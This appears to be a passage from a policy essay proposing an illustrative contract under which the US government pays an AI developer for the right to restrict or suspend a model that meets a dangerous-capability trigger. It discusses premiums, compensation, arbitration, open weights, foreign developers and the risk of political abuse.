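The terms below are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them. They use the invented developer from the pricing example, which has a 5 percent chance each year of a 60-day suspension that would cost it $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion in total.

| Term | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agreed test shows that the model gives serious help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack, beyond what older public models give |
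| Decision-maker | The Secretary of Commerce, with written reasons; a standing panel of three examiners reviews the evidence within ten days |
| Graded restrictions | Block certain users; limit features or rate of use; suspend public access but keep approved critical customers; shut the model down entirely, including internal use |
| Duration | A five-year contract; ten days of restriction on the Secretary's decision alone, and up to 60 days a year if the panel confirms the trigger |
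| Premium | $45 million a year |
| Exercise payment | 25 percent of lost margin, or $5 million a day for a full suspension; 100 percent if the panel finds no trigger |
| Cap | $300 million a year |
| Exclusions | No exercise payment if the developer concealed a known danger or failed its last safety audit |
| Duty to disclose | Run the agreed tests before each release and report any result that meets the trigger within 72 hours |
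| Arbitration | The panel settles disputes over money within 60 days; a dispute over money doesn't delay or lift a restriction |

The premium is $45 million a year, or 5 percent of the $900 million that the developer would still lose in a full suspension. It does not include the cost of false alarms. Because the government would cover only 25 percent of the loss, the developer would still have most of its incentive to prevent a suspension. Including the premium, the government would pay an average of $60 million a year for a confirmed trigger. If orders without compensation would usually work, a developer should accept much less.

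The higher rate for false alarms follows from the fairness argument. A developer whose model the panel clears after ten days would receive $200 million, its whole loss. If the panel couldn't reach a conclusion, the restriction would end but the rate would stay at 25 percent, because a higher rate would reward developers whose own records failed to settle the question. Officials who remained worried could still use any power a statute gave them.

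The restrictions follow a scheme in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which describes how a developer could respond when it discovers a danger after release. The paper recommends preparing several measures short of a shutdown, including limits on users, speed, features and uses, and matching the measure to the threat. For example, slower access might be enough to stop a large automated campaign, while filters on the model's answers suit a biological danger better. The paper also recommends that developers write these measures into their customers' contracts, which would reduce disputes when they impose a restriction.

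Requiring developers to run an agreed list of tests prevents them from keeping their payment by not looking for danger, as pesticide manufacturers could under the 1972 law. The list would go out of date quickly, so the panel should be able to add tests every few months. A developer that withdrew a model voluntarily would receive the same payment as one ordered to withdraw it, if the panel confirmed that the trigger condition had been met.

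The cap also helps the contract qualify for binding arbitration, which federal law lets agencies agree to only if the agreement specifies the largest sum the arbitrators may award. Under the shipping regulations, an owner that disputes a decision appeals to the head of the agency or the military command that made it, whose answer is final. To avoid this, the government and the developer should each appoint one examiner when they sign the contract, and those two should choose the third.

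### Hard cases

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, so switching off the developer's own service achieves little. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable. The contract should cover only models whose weights the developer controls. It should also forbid the developer to publish a covered model's weights during the five years without the panel's consent, and require it to repay its premiums for that model if it does. If thieves publish the weights, the developer hasn't broken that promise, but the government would have little reason to pay for a suspension that no longer protected anyone.

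An American agency can't inspect or switch off a foreign developer's servers in another country, and the developer's own government might forbid the company to comply. When a shipping company has a foreign parent, the shipping programme requires the chief executive of the American subsidiary to certify that no foreign law would prevent it from performing, and the parent to promise not to influence the ship's operation against American interests. But a ship under the American flag is also subject to American law, and the government can requisition it in an emergency. The government would have neither safeguard with a model on a foreign server. The contract would be worth signing only for the part of the service that runs in the United States, with payments based on American sales and held back until the developer has complied.

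A developer suspended while its rivals continue may lose customers permanently, and the public gains little if those customers move to an equally dangerous model. Officials should have to test rival models with the same technique within a set period, such as two weeks. If a rival's model also meets the trigger and officials leave it running, the suspended developer should receive compensation for its full loss until officials act. Each developer would then have a reason to report dangers it found in competitors' products to officials, which would be useful as long as the panel checked the reports.

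The shipping law suggests a cheaper way to protect the business. A shipowner may hire a foreign vessel while its own is away, and a suspended developer could similarly serve its customers with an older model or resell access to a rival's approved one. It would keep its customers and some of the revenue, so the government would owe it less. But rivals might refuse to supply it, and a contract between the government and one developer can't compel them.

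*Customers who lose service.* A customer has no rights under the contract unless the contract grants them, and *Omnia*, the steel contract case, suggests that the customer has no constitutional claim either. Some protection would be easy to add. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer limits general use but exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. The specimen contract could require a list of such customers and a tested fallback for each. The panel would need the power to override the list when the danger came from the model itself rather than from people misusing it.

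For everyone else, the developer should refund prepaid fees before it keeps any of the exercise payment. If customers had prepaid $3 million for each day of a suspension, the developer would keep $2 million of its $5 million. Congress could also create a fund for small customers' lost business, but it would have to limit claims tightly, because almost any business that used the model could say the suspension had cost it sales.

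An official could use the right for political ends. A Secretary might, for example, suspend a model a month before an election because the developer's chief executive has criticised the President. Under the specimen contract, the Secretary would have to publish reasons, and the restriction would end after ten days unless the panel confirmed the trigger. The $200 million owed for a false alarm probably wouldn't deter the Secretary, but an independent finding that there was no trigger would embarrass the administration and help the developer in court. Ten days could still be long enough to do the damage. A contract could require the panel's approval beforehand during an election campaign, though this could delay a necessary suspension.

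An official could avoid the contract by acting under another law, as the Commerce Department did in June with export controls. The contract should therefore require payment for any federal restriction based on the model's dangers, whichever power the government uses and whatever reason it gives. If the government cited only national security for an order, the panel would have to decide the real reason, and the government might refuse to show it the evidence. If the government refused, the panel should assume that the contract covers the order.

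An administration could also use the right to give money to a favoured developer by suspending its model without good reason. The developer would lose money if only 25 percent of its loss were covered, but a false alarm pays the full loss, so a friendly developer with few sales to lose might go along with one. It would make little profit from this if the payment were based on audited margin. The premium is easier to abuse because the developer receives it for doing very little. Congress should require officials to offer every developer the same formula and to publish what each one receives.
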